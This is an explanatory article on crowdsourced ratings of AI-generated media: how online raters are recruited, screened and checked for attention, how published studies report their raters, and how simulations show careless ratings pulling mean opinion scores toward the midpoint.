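# Crowdsourced ratings of AI-generated media: who the raters are, how their attention is checked, and what this does to the scores

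## How online raters are recruited, screened and asked to score generated media

Crowdsourced rating measures how good synthetic speech, images, video or animation seem to people. A researcher posts samples on a website where people do short paid tasks, each rater scores a batch at home, and the researcher averages the scores. Developers use these averages to compare generative models. The method's weakness is that nobody watches the raters work. When a rater gives a clean recording 2 out of 5, the researcher has to guess whether that person was not listening, could not hear the recording properly, misread the scale, or disliked the voice.

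### Why people still do the scoring

Software can also score media at almost no cost, but its scores match people's only loosely. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023), in *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, compared two automatic predictors of speech quality with listeners' ratings and found correlations between 0.478 and 0.700 (1 is a perfect match). Other media have the same problem. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure for cleaned-up images, gives every pixel equal weight, unlike human vision. Morrison, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation*, list this and several similar failures. They add that a predictor trained on human judgments is guaranteed to be related to those judgments only within the range of its training data. A new generative model may well produce samples outside that range, which are the ones researchers most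 want scored.

Online raters are faster and cheaper than the older alternative, a laboratory panel in a quiet room with identical headphones. Few research groups have such a panel. But online raters use their own headphones and screens, and their background noise varies.

### Rating formats

The simplest format shows one sample at a time and asks for a rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average over raters is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 5 give a MOS of 4.0. The format is cheap and can handle many systems at once, but a score depends on what else is in the test. Morrison and colleagues warn that raters score a finished model closer to real recordings when the study also includes much worse versions of it. A system with a MOS of 4.1 in one study is therefore not necessarily better than one with a MOS of 4.0 in another.

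In MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), raters compare several versions of a clip side by side and score each from 0 to 100. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines the procedure in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and at least two "anchors", one with everything above 3.5 kHz filtered out and one with everything above 7 kHz filtered out. A rater's data are excluded if he or she scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of items, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If more than a quarter of raters score that anchor above 90 for a particular clip, the clip should not count towards excluding anyone, because the filtering may not have damaged it much. ITU wrote the procedure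 for experienced listeners, and it criticises the common use of the name for tests with no reference or anchors. Morrison and colleagues call their own online versions "MUSHRA-style" for that reason.

In pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two samples (an A/B test) or says which of two is closer to a third (ABX). This method needs fewer raters to detect small differences that a five-point scale obscures. The number of pairs to rate grows quickly with the number of systems, and ten systems make 45 pairs.

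The last common format asks whether a sample is real or generated. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) standardised it for images. Each rater sees 50 photographs and 50 generated pictures, with no time limit, and the model's score is the percentage that raters get wrong. A score of 50% means raters do no better than chance, and a higher score means the generated pictures look more real than the photographs. Of the generators tested on high-resolution faces, StyleGAN scored highest, at 27.6%. Realism is narrower than quality, so a blurred but genuine photograph should get "real" here and perhaps a 2 on a five-point quality scale.

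### The platforms and their filters

Much of the research on crowdsourced ratings, including HYPE, ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026) after 21 years (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). By default, every task was open to every active rater. Researchers could filter raters by number of completed tasks, percentage of past work approved by requesters, country or US state, and a "Masters" badge that Amazon awarded for sustained good performance. The standard filters in Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* do not include first language, so researchers studying English speech could use them to filter for location in the United States but not for native speakers.

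An approval-rate threshold of 95% let in every newcomer, because Amazon set the rate at 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submitted assignments so that a single rejection would not swing it too far. Requiring a minimum number of completed tasks keeps newcomers out, but experience and a good record did not guarantee sensible answers. Kay (2025) gave Mechanical Turk raters pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Over 96% of the pairs correlated positively, meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Recruiting only "high-reputation" and "high-productivity" participants did not fix this. The study used questionnaires, so its result applies only indirectly to media ratings.

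Prolific, which recruits mainly for academic research, offers several hundred filters, including country of residence, first language, fluent languages and approval rate. Prolific verifies age and country itself, but participants report most of the other information. They cannot see which filters a study uses, so they have little to gain by guessing which answers would qualify them. Prolific does not guarantee fluent English, so researchers have to set the language filter explicitly. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study* explains that researchers can also set a minimum or maximum number of previous submissions, which helps them recruit more or less experienced raters.

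Prolific also screens people before they join. According to its *Methodological Justification Pack*, last updated in March 2026, applicants must pass an identity check with a document and a live video selfie, and studies must pay at least $8 (£6) an hour. Researchers rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025, which Prolific credits to its early screening. Because rejections are so rare, nearly everyone's approval rate must be close to 100%, so filtering by approval rate excludes very few people.

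These filters don't show whether a rater can hear a faint hiss or owns a decent screen, so researchers have to check for both during the study.

### One session under P.808

The most fully specified procedure is ITU-T Recommendation P.808, whose current edition is ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). It adapts the telephone industry's laboratory listening test for raters at home. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) presents free software for running the procedure on Mechanical Turk. Naderi and colleagues later extended the software so that raters could score several aspects of speech, such as noise and echo, separately. A first session in the later version runs as follows.

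The rater first takes a hearing test by listening to groups of three spoken digits and typing them in. Next, a bandwidth check plays five samples, each with two parts separated by a beep, and the rater says whether the parts differ. In three of the samples, the second part has added noise at frequencies that cheaper equipment may not reproduce, so a rater who hears no difference in them may have the wrong headphones for the study.

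The rater then takes an environment test, which involves listening to four pairs of clips and picking the better-sounding clip in each. Someone listening somewhere noisy, such as beside a busy road, will tend to fail. Because noise levels can change, a pass expires after 30 minutes in the 2020 software and after two hours in the later version.

Then the rater reads the instructions, listens to examples, sets a comfortable volume and rates seven training clips, with live feedback on the answers. The ratings that count come next, on ten clips with a gold question and a trapping question hidden among them. The gold question is a real clip whose quality is plainly excellent or terrible, and the rater's score must be close to the known answer. The trapping question starts as an ordinary clip, but a synthetic voice interrupts and asks for a particular rating. A rater who continues to a second batch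 goes straight to the clips as long as the earlier passes are still valid.

The P.808 software decides separately whether to pay the rater for each finished batch and whether to use the ratings. It accepts the submission, so that the rater gets paid, if every clip played to the end and the rater passed a test for wearing both earpieces and answered the trapping question correctly. It uses the ratings only if the rater also passed the environment test, answered the gold question correctly and varied the scores enough. A person who listened honestly in a noisy kitchen is therefore paid, but the scores are discarded. Over five trial runs in 2020, the software's screening approved about 89% of submissions on average.

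Discarding a batch of ratings without rejecting it is fair to raters, because a rejection means lost pay and a worse record when they apply for other work. However, it also means that approval rates do not reflect most of the failures that matter for listening tests. A rater with poor surroundings can have batches discarded for months and still have a 100% approval rate.

Payment rules differ between platforms, so the P.808 conditions cannot be applied unchanged on all of them. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* lets a researcher reject a submission after one failed attention check if the study lasts under five minutes, and after two if it is longer. It accepts only explicit instructions and absurd statements, such as a claim to swim the Atlantic to work every day, as checks, so a gold question does not qualify. Prolific also requires researchers to screen for eligibility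 through its filters rather than inside the study, with some exceptions, so a hearing test halfway through would need to be one of those exceptions.

### What each check catches, and what gets past it

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer (trapping question) | Raters who do not listen or read to the end | Raters who wait for the instruction and click at random otherwise |
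| Gold question | Scores unrelated to the sample; silent or broken playback | Raters who notice only gross faults; anyone who always answers 5, if the gold clip is excellent |
| Repeated sample | Random answers | Raters who always give the same score; raters with consistently bad equipment |
| Timing | Skipped clips and impossibly fast answers | A clip that plays to an empty chair |
| Identical answers throughout | One-button clicking | Random clicking |
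| Headphone test | Loudspeakers, or one earpiece missing | Inattention once the test is over |
| Colour-vision test | Colour blindness, and perhaps a badly set screen | Inattention; small or dim screens |

Raters who click at random can also pass some of these checks by luck. On a single five-point scale, a random clicker gets a trapping question right one time in five. If a gold question accepts the right answer or its neighbour, the same clicker passes it two times in five, and passes both questions in 8% of sessions. In a study with hundreds of sessions, a few random clickers will get through. Asking raters to score several qualities at once makes this less likely. Naderi and colleagues found that the best gold clips had one severe fault and were clearly free of another, so no single answer was right for every scale.

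Honest raters also fail attention checks. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* points out that when a check looks much like the questions around it, people who already understand the task may stop reading the full text. Identical scores can be accurate if the samples are alike. This happens more often as generators improve, because all the clips in a batch may deserve a 5. Raters who are paying attention can also fail a check spoken in English because they don't understand the instruction.

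Equipment checks also have limits. Naderi (2017), in *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing*, had raters do short sums whose digits moved between the left and right channels, a task that is hard with one earpiece. A less intrusive method is to check the browser's list of audio devices. Naderi and Cutler tried this and detected a headset in only 40.1% of sessions, but many headphones without a microphone never appear in that list, so failing to detect headphones is weak evidence that a rater had none.

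Naderi and Cutler (2022) built a video counterpart to the speech software, described in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*. It sets qualifications for the rater, the surroundings, the hardware and the network connection, and includes gold and trapping questions. The network matters because a stalled download can look like a fault in the clip.

Whether screening and attention checks improve the scores has to be tested by experiment. Prolific cautions that adding a check may also change how people answer the rest of the study.

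### HYPE and the qualification test

Researchers can also test raters beforehand and admit only those who pass, instead of catching bad raters during the task. In HYPE, an early example, each rater judged 100 images, half of them real, before scoring any model. There was no time limit, and the pass mark was 65%. The generated images came in equal numbers from several generators, so that the test would not favour raters familiar with one model's mistakes.

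Zhou and colleagues chose that mark so that guessers would rarely get in. A person who tosses a coin for each image gets 65 or more right with probability

P(X ≥ 65) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed over k from 65 to 100, ≈ 0.0018,

or about one in 570, which the paper rounds to one in a thousand. (The paper also describes the requirement as 65% of "both real and fake images". If that meant 65% of each kind separately, a guesser's chance would drop below one in 3,000.) Passing raters then earned two cents for every correct answer, which typically came to $12 an hour and gave them a reason to keep looking.

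The test is very good at screening out guessers, but it also rejects people who are trying. Someone who studies every image and is right 60% of the time, clearly better than chance, has only about an 18% chance of reaching the passing score of 65 out of 100. Those who pass are skilled at spotting fakes, so the final score measures how well a model fools skilled people. The wider public would probably be easier to fool. Zhou and colleagues say the threshold can be adjusted depending on the generators and on how discerning the raters should be. It would need adjusting for better generators, because if nobody could tell the fakes from photographs, attentive raters would pass only by luck, as often as people who guess.

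### Four raters behind one odd score

Suppose a speech clip has an obvious hiss, and most raters give it a 2 but one gives it a 5. At least four kinds of rater could have given that 5.

Four raters might each give a hissy speech recording a high score for a different reason. The first clicked without listening. The second couldn't hear the hiss because its pitch was too high for her ears or her laptop speakers. Similarly, in a pronunciation test, a rater might not know the language well enough to notice a mistake. The third thought the question was about how pleasant the speaker sounded. The fourth heard the hiss and understood the question, but didn't mind hiss.

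Each kind of rater calls for a different response. A careless rater's answers contain no information about the clip, so removing them loses only the money paid for them. An unable rater accurately reports what she could see or hear, and whether her answers belong in the data depends on the purpose of the study. A company that sells to people with laptop speakers might want them. Clearer instructions would have helped the third rater, and Prolific's rules allow for such misunderstandings. Researchers may not reject anyone for failing a comprehension check. They must allow at least two attempts, and should then ask anyone who still fails to withdraw. The fourth rater's score is part of what an opinion score is supposed to measure, and removing it makes the public look more unanimous than it is.

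Checks only partly separate these kinds of rater. A trapping question sometimes identifies the first kind, and a hearing or headphone test identifies many of the second. The third and fourth can pass everything except perhaps a gold question, and if they fail that, they look the same to the researcher as careless raters. For laboratory tests, ITU tells experimenters to investigate an outlying score by checking the recording of the session or asking whether the listener meant the grade, and to remove the score only if it proves to be an error. An online researcher with 300 anonymous raters can seldom do this and usually applies a rule for removing scores instead.

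### Agreement, reliability and validity

How much damage a rule can do depends on what it measures, and three easily confused words help explain this. In the invented example below, four raters score four clips twice, a week apart. Raters 1 and 2 use laptop speakers that hide hiss, rater 3 wears good headphones, and rater 4 clicks at random. The last row gives the average from a laboratory panel.

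| | Clean clip | Faint hiss | Loud hiss | Drop-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 4, then 4 | 2, then 2 |
| Rater 2 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 2, then 2 |
| Rater 3 | 5, then 5 | 3, then 3 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
| Rater 4 | 3, then 5 | 4, then 1 | 3, then 4 | 5, then 2 |
| Laboratory | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' scores match on the same samples. Raters 1 and 2 agree perfectly in the first week. Reliability is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Raters 1 and 3 are perfectly reliable, while rater 4 is very unreliable. Validity is whether the scores measure what they should. If the laboratory panel is the standard, only rater 3's scores are close to the panel's on every clip.

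A repeated-sample check would catch only rater 4. Removing everyone who disagreed with the majority would also drop rater 3, the only person who heard the hiss. The first-week average for the loud hiss would then rise from 3.25 to 4.0, more than twice the laboratory's figure, and the remaining raters would agree perfectly.

Reliability can also describe a whole panel's average scores, which matters most when researchers compare models. Naderi and Cutler ran the same test of noise-removal software on five days with different raters each time. The models' scores correlated almost perfectly from run to run, at 0.994. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which also falls when one panel gives higher scores overall than another, was 0.719. It rose to 0.907 once they subtracted each panel's score for the unprocessed recordings. The differences between models were therefore more repeatable than the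 absolute scores. Scores for individual clips are less reliable than averages for models. In the later study by Naderi and colleagues, the first of five runs correlated with the other four at 0.96 to 0.98 when they compared models on overall quality, but at only 0.78 to 0.82 when they compared individual clips.

To test validity, Naderi and Cutler had online raters score 200 speech files from an old laboratory experiment. With equal numbers of votes, the online and laboratory averages correlated at 0.954 and typically differed by about a quarter of a point. This is good evidence for telephone speech with transmission faults, which is what the files contained. The result may not carry over to generated media, because judging speech with the wrong emotion or a video of a six-fingered hand requires a different kind of judgment.

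Comparing online raters with experts is also more informative when the experts agree with one another. Naderi and colleagues found that online and expert ratings had a correlation of 0.991 across models for overall quality, but only 0.487 for "coloration", the muffled or thin sound that comes from a distorted frequency range. The experts also agreed little with one another on coloration (ICC = 0.267), so the low correlation may not be the online raters' fault.

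## What published studies report about their raters

An odd score can come from a rater's cheap headphones or from honest taste, and readers of a published study know only what it reports about its raters. Often this is a single line, such as "20 listeners took part in a MOS test". Four research groups have counted which details about raters appear in published papers. The newest count covers papers on generated text, and the counts for speech, images and video are older and smaller.

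### Text papers from 2024 and 2025

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined how researchers describe the people who judge computer-written summaries, dialogue, stories and other long texts. They used keyword searches and three language models to narrow 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences to 1,891 that seemed to use human evaluation. They then selected 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, to read by hand. Five coders found that 284 fit the audit and answered 37 questions about each. The 20 core questions asked only whether the paper reported a particular detail.

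The coding gave credit for any information, so a remark that the raters were graduate students should have counted as demographic information. Even so, 29% of the papers gave no rater demographics and 65% named no recruitment platform. Only 6% described filtering the data after collection, for example with attention checks. Among the papers that gave some demographics, 48% gave education, 27% language, 12% gender and 9% country of residence. Roughly one in 12 of all the papers therefore gave gender, and one in 16 gave country.

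Most papers stated what the raters judged (98%) and how many samples they judged (85%). Fewer reported pay (29%) or ethics review (11%). The median paper reported seven of the 20 core details, whereas Mei and colleagues would expect 15 or 16 from most studies. They also used a language model to code all 1,891 papers on the questions it could answer fairly accurately, and found that reporting rates were about the same from 2023 to 2025.

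The human coders also disagreed on some answers. In a trial on five papers, the three assistants gave the same answer as the lead coders to 81% of the yes/no questions (Cohen's kappa 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but coding mistakes are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 6%.

These results apply only partly to generated media, because text researchers tend to use very small panels. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Half of the papers with some demographic information used people they described as experts, and 13% used the papers' own authors. If three colleagues rate some stories, there may be no platform to name, and hiding a trapping question among the stories would be odd. The 65% and 6% figures may therefore look worse than they would for studies that recruit hundreds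 of strangers online. The shortage of information on gender and country is more likely to apply, since these details are no harder to report for speech or video than for text. They may also matter more for speech and video, since a rater's country affects, for instance, which accents sound natural.

### Older counts for speech, images and video

The best audit of speech papers is *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023). Chiang, Huang and Lee took every paper from Interspeech 2022, a large speech conference, that was in the speech synthesis track or had "speech synthesis" in its title. They kept the 80 that used MOS tests and checked which details from a list each one reported.

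Of the 80 papers, 62 did not name a recruitment platform. Eleven used Mechanical Turk, two used Prolific, one used a Microsoft platform, and four mentioned crowdsourcing without naming a site. Only nine gave the raters' location, and 49 did not say whether the raters were native speakers of the language they were judging. Sixty-eight described neither a rater qualification nor a way of handling invalid answers. None gave enough detail to repeat the listening test under the same conditions. Chiang and colleagues then had different groups of raters score the same clips and got at least three different rankings of the models, which suggests that the missing details can affect the results.

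In some of the 62 papers, the researchers may have paid anonymous raters online and not named the platform. In others, they may have asked their friends, since Chiang and colleagues note that graduate students often find raters through personal networks. A reader can't tell which happened in a given paper.

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) covers 37 papers, found by searching three computer vision conferences from 2017 to 2022 for "text to image" and adding some recent papers from elsewhere. Only 20 of the 37 used human evaluation, and none of those reported inter-rater agreement. Eleven of the 20 gave the number of raters, four gave the number of ratings per image, and 17 did not say where the raters came from.

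The three audits cover some of the same details, so their results can be compared. Each percentage is the share of papers that reported the detail, among those that used human evaluation.

| Detail | Text: Mei and colleagues (284 papers) | Speech: Chiang and colleagues (80 papers) | Images: Otani and colleagues (20 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 77% | About two-thirds | 55% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% | 23% | 15% |
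| Instructions to raters | 52% | 36% | 25% |
| Rater eligibility or qualifications | 14% | 15% | 10% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% | No figure | 0% |

The media papers look worse on most rows of the table, but they are also older, and each research group used its own definitions. For instance, the speech figure for qualifications includes papers that only explained how they dealt with invalid answers. The table is therefore weak evidence that media researchers report less than text researchers, but better evidence that rater eligibility gets little attention in all three fields.

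Video papers have similar gaps. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Of these, 44 used only automatic measures. Just two of the other 45 used inter-rater agreement to check the quality of the ratings. Most authors recruited raters themselves instead of using a platform, often without training them or checking their work. Only a handful of those who used a platform mentioned their eligibility filters.

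Searches found no 2025 or 2026 audit of image, video, speech or gesture papers. *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality* (2025) notes that a 2022 review of 22 gesture studies by Wolfert and colleagues looked at participant samples, among other things. Nobody seems to have measured whether reporting in media papers has improved since then, so the recent evidence comes from individual studies.

### Fuller reporting in the GENEA gesture challenge

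GENEA is a recurring challenge in which research teams build systems that generate gestures to accompany speech. The organisers show every system's output on the same animated figure and pay online raters to judge it. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues, 2023) describes the four rating studies of the 2022 round. In two of them, raters judged how human-like the movement looked. In the other two, on "appropriateness", they judged which of two clips had gestures that better matched the speech.

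All the raters came from Prolific. They had to live in one of six English-speaking countries, have English as their first language and use a computer, not a phone or tablet. At the end they filled in a short anonymous questionnaire. The organisers published a demographic table, which is condensed below.

| Study | Raters | Living in the UK | Women | Men | Preferred not to say | Age (mean ± standard deviation) |
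|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, full body | 121 | 110 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 38 ± 12 |
| Human-likeness, upper body | 150 | 134 | 74 | 75 | 1 | 40 ± 13 |
| Appropriateness, full body | 247 | 211 | 137 | 107 | 3 | 38 ± 14 |
| Appropriateness, upper body | 304 | 256 | 127 | 173 | 4 | 38 ± 13 |

The eligibility rule allowed raters from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the USA, but people living in the UK filled 711 of the 822 places (86%). One person could take part in more than one study, so there may have been fewer than 822 people. Women made up 55% of the full-body appropriateness panel and 42% of the upper-body appropriateness panel. Because the table includes these figures, readers comparing the two studies can consider whether the difference matters.

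Each rater also faced four attention checks. In the human-likeness studies, a message over the video told the rater to give it a score between 5 and 95, specifying the number, and the rater had to set the slider within three points of it. In the appropriateness studies, a written message or a synthetic voice told the rater to report the video as broken. The messages came a few seconds into the clip, so people who watched only the beginning would probably miss them.

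The organisers followed Prolific's rules and removed people without pay only if they failed two or more checks. Someone moving the sliders at random would pass at least three of the four checks only about once in 800 attempts, because a slider set at random between 0 and 100 lands within three points of the target about 7% of the time.

Raters could press the "broken" button to skip a video without answering, so Kucherenko and colleagues kept the button inactive for the first five seconds and removed anyone who used it more than three times on ordinary pages. Of the 822 sets of ratings they kept, 25 came from someone who had failed one check. In describing the checks, they don't report how many people they removed, so readers can't work out how common failure was.

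Some recent studies report even more about their raters. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) had 654 raters aged 18 to 82, with a mean age of 42.1, half of them women. Of these raters, 60% described themselves as White, 26% as Black, 6% as Asian and 5% as mixed. The paper gives these details in a few sentences, along with its eligibility rules, which included living in the US, speaking English natively and reporting no hearing difficulties. *Reality Check* (2026), a study of how an animated character's face affects ratings of its gestures, reports less but does give its raters' gender and age (63 women and 68 men, aged 21 to 72).

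### Datasets that describe their raters only in part

Good reporting matters even more for datasets of ratings, because developers use them to train software that predicts human scores. Anything unusual about the raters can then affect the software's scores for years.

Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025), in *RAISE*, had 47 people rate how real 600 images looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the images, 480 were generated and 120 were photographs. The raters were 41 men and six women aged 20 to 31, with a mean age of 23.5. In eyesight tests, 45 had normal colour vision and 44 had normal or corrected sharpness of vision. When asked about their experience with AI images, 28 reported earlier exposure to AI-generated content. These details are more relevant to the task than those many studies provide, but the description of the study omits the raters' country and how the researchers recruited them.

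Each person rated 300 of the 600 images, so an average image got about 23 or 24 ratings. Only about three of those came from women, far too few to show whether women judged a given image differently. Software trained on these scores will learn what looks real to a group of mostly male raters in their twenties. Mukherjee and colleagues reported their raters' gender and age, so readers can at least ask whether the images would look as real to other people. They also dropped three raters as statistical outliers, but didn't say whether these were the people who had done poorly on the eye tests.

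Zhang, Kou and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set for *Q-Eval-100K*, spending around $150,000 on about 960,000 ratings of 60,000 images and 40,000 videos. More than 200 raters worked in a controlled indoor setting, so this was not online crowdsourcing. The researchers describe them as aged 18 to 52 and from "various professional backgrounds", but the description doesn't break them down by gender or country.

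The paper gives much more detail about quality control. Experts first agreed on scores for 5,000 of the samples, which the researchers mixed into the raters' work without identifying them. The researchers accepted a batch of ratings only if its scores for those samples had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the experts' scores. As with gold questions, this check could also reject attentive people whose taste differs from the experts'. The paper lists as a limitation that cultural factors could affect how well the results generalise, but other researchers can't judge how serious this is without knowing the raters' countries.

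General claims of diversity are even less informative. *OpenS2V-Nexus* (2025), a benchmark for video generation, describes its raters as students and members of the public from an international pool that included China and the United States. It concludes that this mix "ensures both the reliability and generalizability" of the results. A varied panel may well make the results more generalisable, depending on how many people came from each group, but the description gives no numbers. Variety does not ensure reliability, because a varied panel can be as careless as a uniform one, and its scores will agree less if its members judge differently.

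### Reporting templates

Otani and colleagues offer a template for image studies, with a table of details to report and a fill-in-the-blank paragraph. It covers the number of captions, raters and ratings per item, the models tested, the rating scale, the platform, rater qualifications, pay, instructions, the interface and inter-rater agreement. It has no field for raters' age, gender or ethnicity. In the worked example, the 148 raters had to be over 18 and hold Mechanical Turk's "Masters" badge. The marketplace and its badge no longer exist, but the template can be used for any platform.

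*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for reviewers. The minimum information is the number of raters, samples per system and ratings per sample, as well as the question, the scale and the statistical test. Demographics are not on that list. Cooper and colleagues ask instead for enough description of the raters to let a reviewer decide whether they were qualified to test the paper's claim. If a synthetic voice is for language learners, for example, then language learners should be among the raters. This is sensible because the important details vary between studies, but authors and reviewers have to decide for themselves how much description is enough.

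*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) makes the simpler recommendation that authors report every platform filter they used. This takes almost no extra work, since researchers have to choose the filters anyway.

Language researchers can use a form called the Human Evaluation Datasheet to record the details of an experiment with human raters. Shimorina and Belz published a version in 2022, and Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025. The form is designed for studies of language systems, but much of the information it covers would apply equally to a study of video.

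There seem to be no published figures on how many papers use either the datasheet or Otani's template. The indirect evidence is that reporting rates in text papers hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, even though earlier versions of the datasheet and other checklists were already available. One likely reason, which Mei and colleagues point out, is that authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. A conference that required a completed form could therefore still receive vague or incorrect answers.

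### Reasons for reporting less, and replies

Some researchers avoid asking for demographics to protect raters' privacy. *GenScale* (2026), which tests whether image generators get the relative sizes of objects right, lists among its protections that raters did not have to disclose demographic attributes. *NAMESAKES* (2026), which tests whether image generators have memorised real people's faces, recruited raters on Mechanical Turk without restricting their country and collected no sensitive or identifying information.

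Raters in the NAMESAKES study first said whether they recognised a person by name, and then judged whether a generated face matched that person's photograph. Which names someone recognises presumably depends a good deal on where they live. The researchers asked raters nothing about themselves, so nobody can find out which countries' celebrities they were likely to know.

Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by collecting little and publishing only totals. *ParsVoice* (2025), a collection of Persian speech, asked its volunteer raters only for age and gender and published a summary. GENEA's questionnaire was anonymous, and a table row covering 121 people identifies nobody. Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold details when the panel is tiny. If three members of one laboratory did the rating, their ages, genders and home countries could easily identify them. In that case, researchers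 could report only that the raters were colleagues.

Conference page limits are another reason. Mei and colleagues respond with a sample paragraph of about 160 words on their own coding study, including who the coders were, how they trained and how well they agreed. Longer material such as instructions and screenshots can go in an appendix, where many authors already put some of it. Mei and colleagues concede that extra documentation takes time and that teams revising a model quickly may reasonably put speed first, but they ask those teams to state this trade-off openly.

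Their model paragraph is a good answer to the complaint about space, but it shows why someone should check these summaries. It gives the coders' agreement on yes/no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, while the paper's methods section gives 81% and 0.51. It also omits the coders' gender and country, although these matter less for reading papers than for judging voices.

The third argument is about honesty. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) criticise Otani and colleagues for publishing their eligibility requirements, because this leads more people to misstate who they are in order to qualify. *SCOOTER* (2025), a later paper on the same evaluation framework, repeats the criticism more cautiously, saying that public requirements "can lead to" more misrepresentation. The concern is reasonable, because an advert for native English speakers gives someone who needs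 the money a reason to claim to be one. Otani and colleagues tried a qualification test that asked raters for their first language and admitted only those who answered English and passed two quiz questions. They also warn that raters can get around location filters with a VPN, which hides a computer's location.

Fazlija and colleagues' solution is to let Prolific apply the filters without announcing them. They also propose tests of the abilities that matter, which raters could not pass by lying on a form. In their planned study, raters must read five images similar to the plates opticians use to detect colour blindness, and then spot the altered picture in at least five of six pairs.

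The risk that raters will misstate their details is no reason to leave the eligibility rules out of the published paper, because the raters have finished by the time it appears. Researchers can keep the rules out of the advert and still report them afterwards, as the GENEA organisers did with their country and language filters. The risk does affect how far readers should trust the reported demographics, except for details that the platform has verified.

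## How careless ratings distort average scores: models and simulations

Even when a paper describes its raters in detail, the share who clicked without paying attention is rarely known. But if we assume a share, we can calculate its effect on the scores with a little algebra.

### Random clicks pull scores towards 3

Suppose attentive raters' scores for a system have mean m and variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean). A share e of all the ratings come instead from random clicks, with each score from 1 to 5 equally likely. Random clicks average 3 and have a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The expected MOS is then

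(1 − e)m + 3e,

and the variance of a single rating is

(1 − e)s² + 2e + e(1 − e)(m − 3)².

The first two terms average the spread of the two kinds of rating. The last term adds the spread caused by the distance between m, where attentive ratings centre, and 3, where random ones do. Random ratings therefore pull average scores towards 3 and usually make the ratings scatter more. Researchers have seen the same pattern in real questionnaire answers. *Understanding professional development challenges of Chinese public health professionals* cites a study by Goldammer and colleagues in which careless answers raised the variance of items and pulled their means towards the midpoint.

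Attentive raters might give system A an average score of 4.2 and system B 3.8, with a variance of 0.8 for each. If a quarter of the ratings are random, A's MOS drops to 3.9 and B's to 3.6, and the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30. The variances rise to 1.37 and 1.22, so the researcher has to detect a smaller difference in noisier data.

With n independent ratings per system, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance error) is √((V₁ + V₂)/n), where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two systems' ratings. The last column below gives the n at which the gap is three times its standard error.

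| Share of random ratings | MOS of A | MOS of B | Gap | Ratings needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.20 | 3.80 | 0.40 | 90 |
| 5% | 4.14 | 3.76 | 0.38 | 113 |
| 10% | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.36 | 141 |
| 25% | 3.90 | 3.60 | 0.30 | 259 |
| 50% | 3.60 | 3.40 | 0.20 | 747 |

When 25% of the ratings are random, the study needs about 2.9 times as many ratings as it would with no careless raters. If the researcher could identify and remove every random rating, collecting 120 per system would be enough, because 90 good ones would remain. Extra ratings reduce only the noise, so A's MOS stays near 3.9 however many people take part.

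### When a ranking can reverse

If the same share e of each system's ratings is random, the expected gap between two systems' average scores is (1 − e) times the true gap. The gap shrinks as e grows but never changes sign, so random clicking that affects both systems equally cannot by itself give the worse system the higher expected score.

Chance is one reason the worse system, B, can outscore A. With 20 independent ratings per system and no careless raters, B would beat A in about 8% of studies. If a quarter of the ratings are random, this rises to about 20%. The risk is greater on a crowded leaderboard. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a public set of 55,000 with random ones and tracked the ranks of three of the 64 chatbots. One rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. These votes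 were on text. The three chatbots together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so each one's rank rested on relatively few votes.

The share of careless ratings can also differ between systems. A's average would drop below B's if more than a third of A's ratings were random and none of B's were. Such a difference might arise if the researcher tested the systems on different days or platforms, or always played A's clips at the end of a long session. Mixing both systems' clips in random order within each session largely prevents it.

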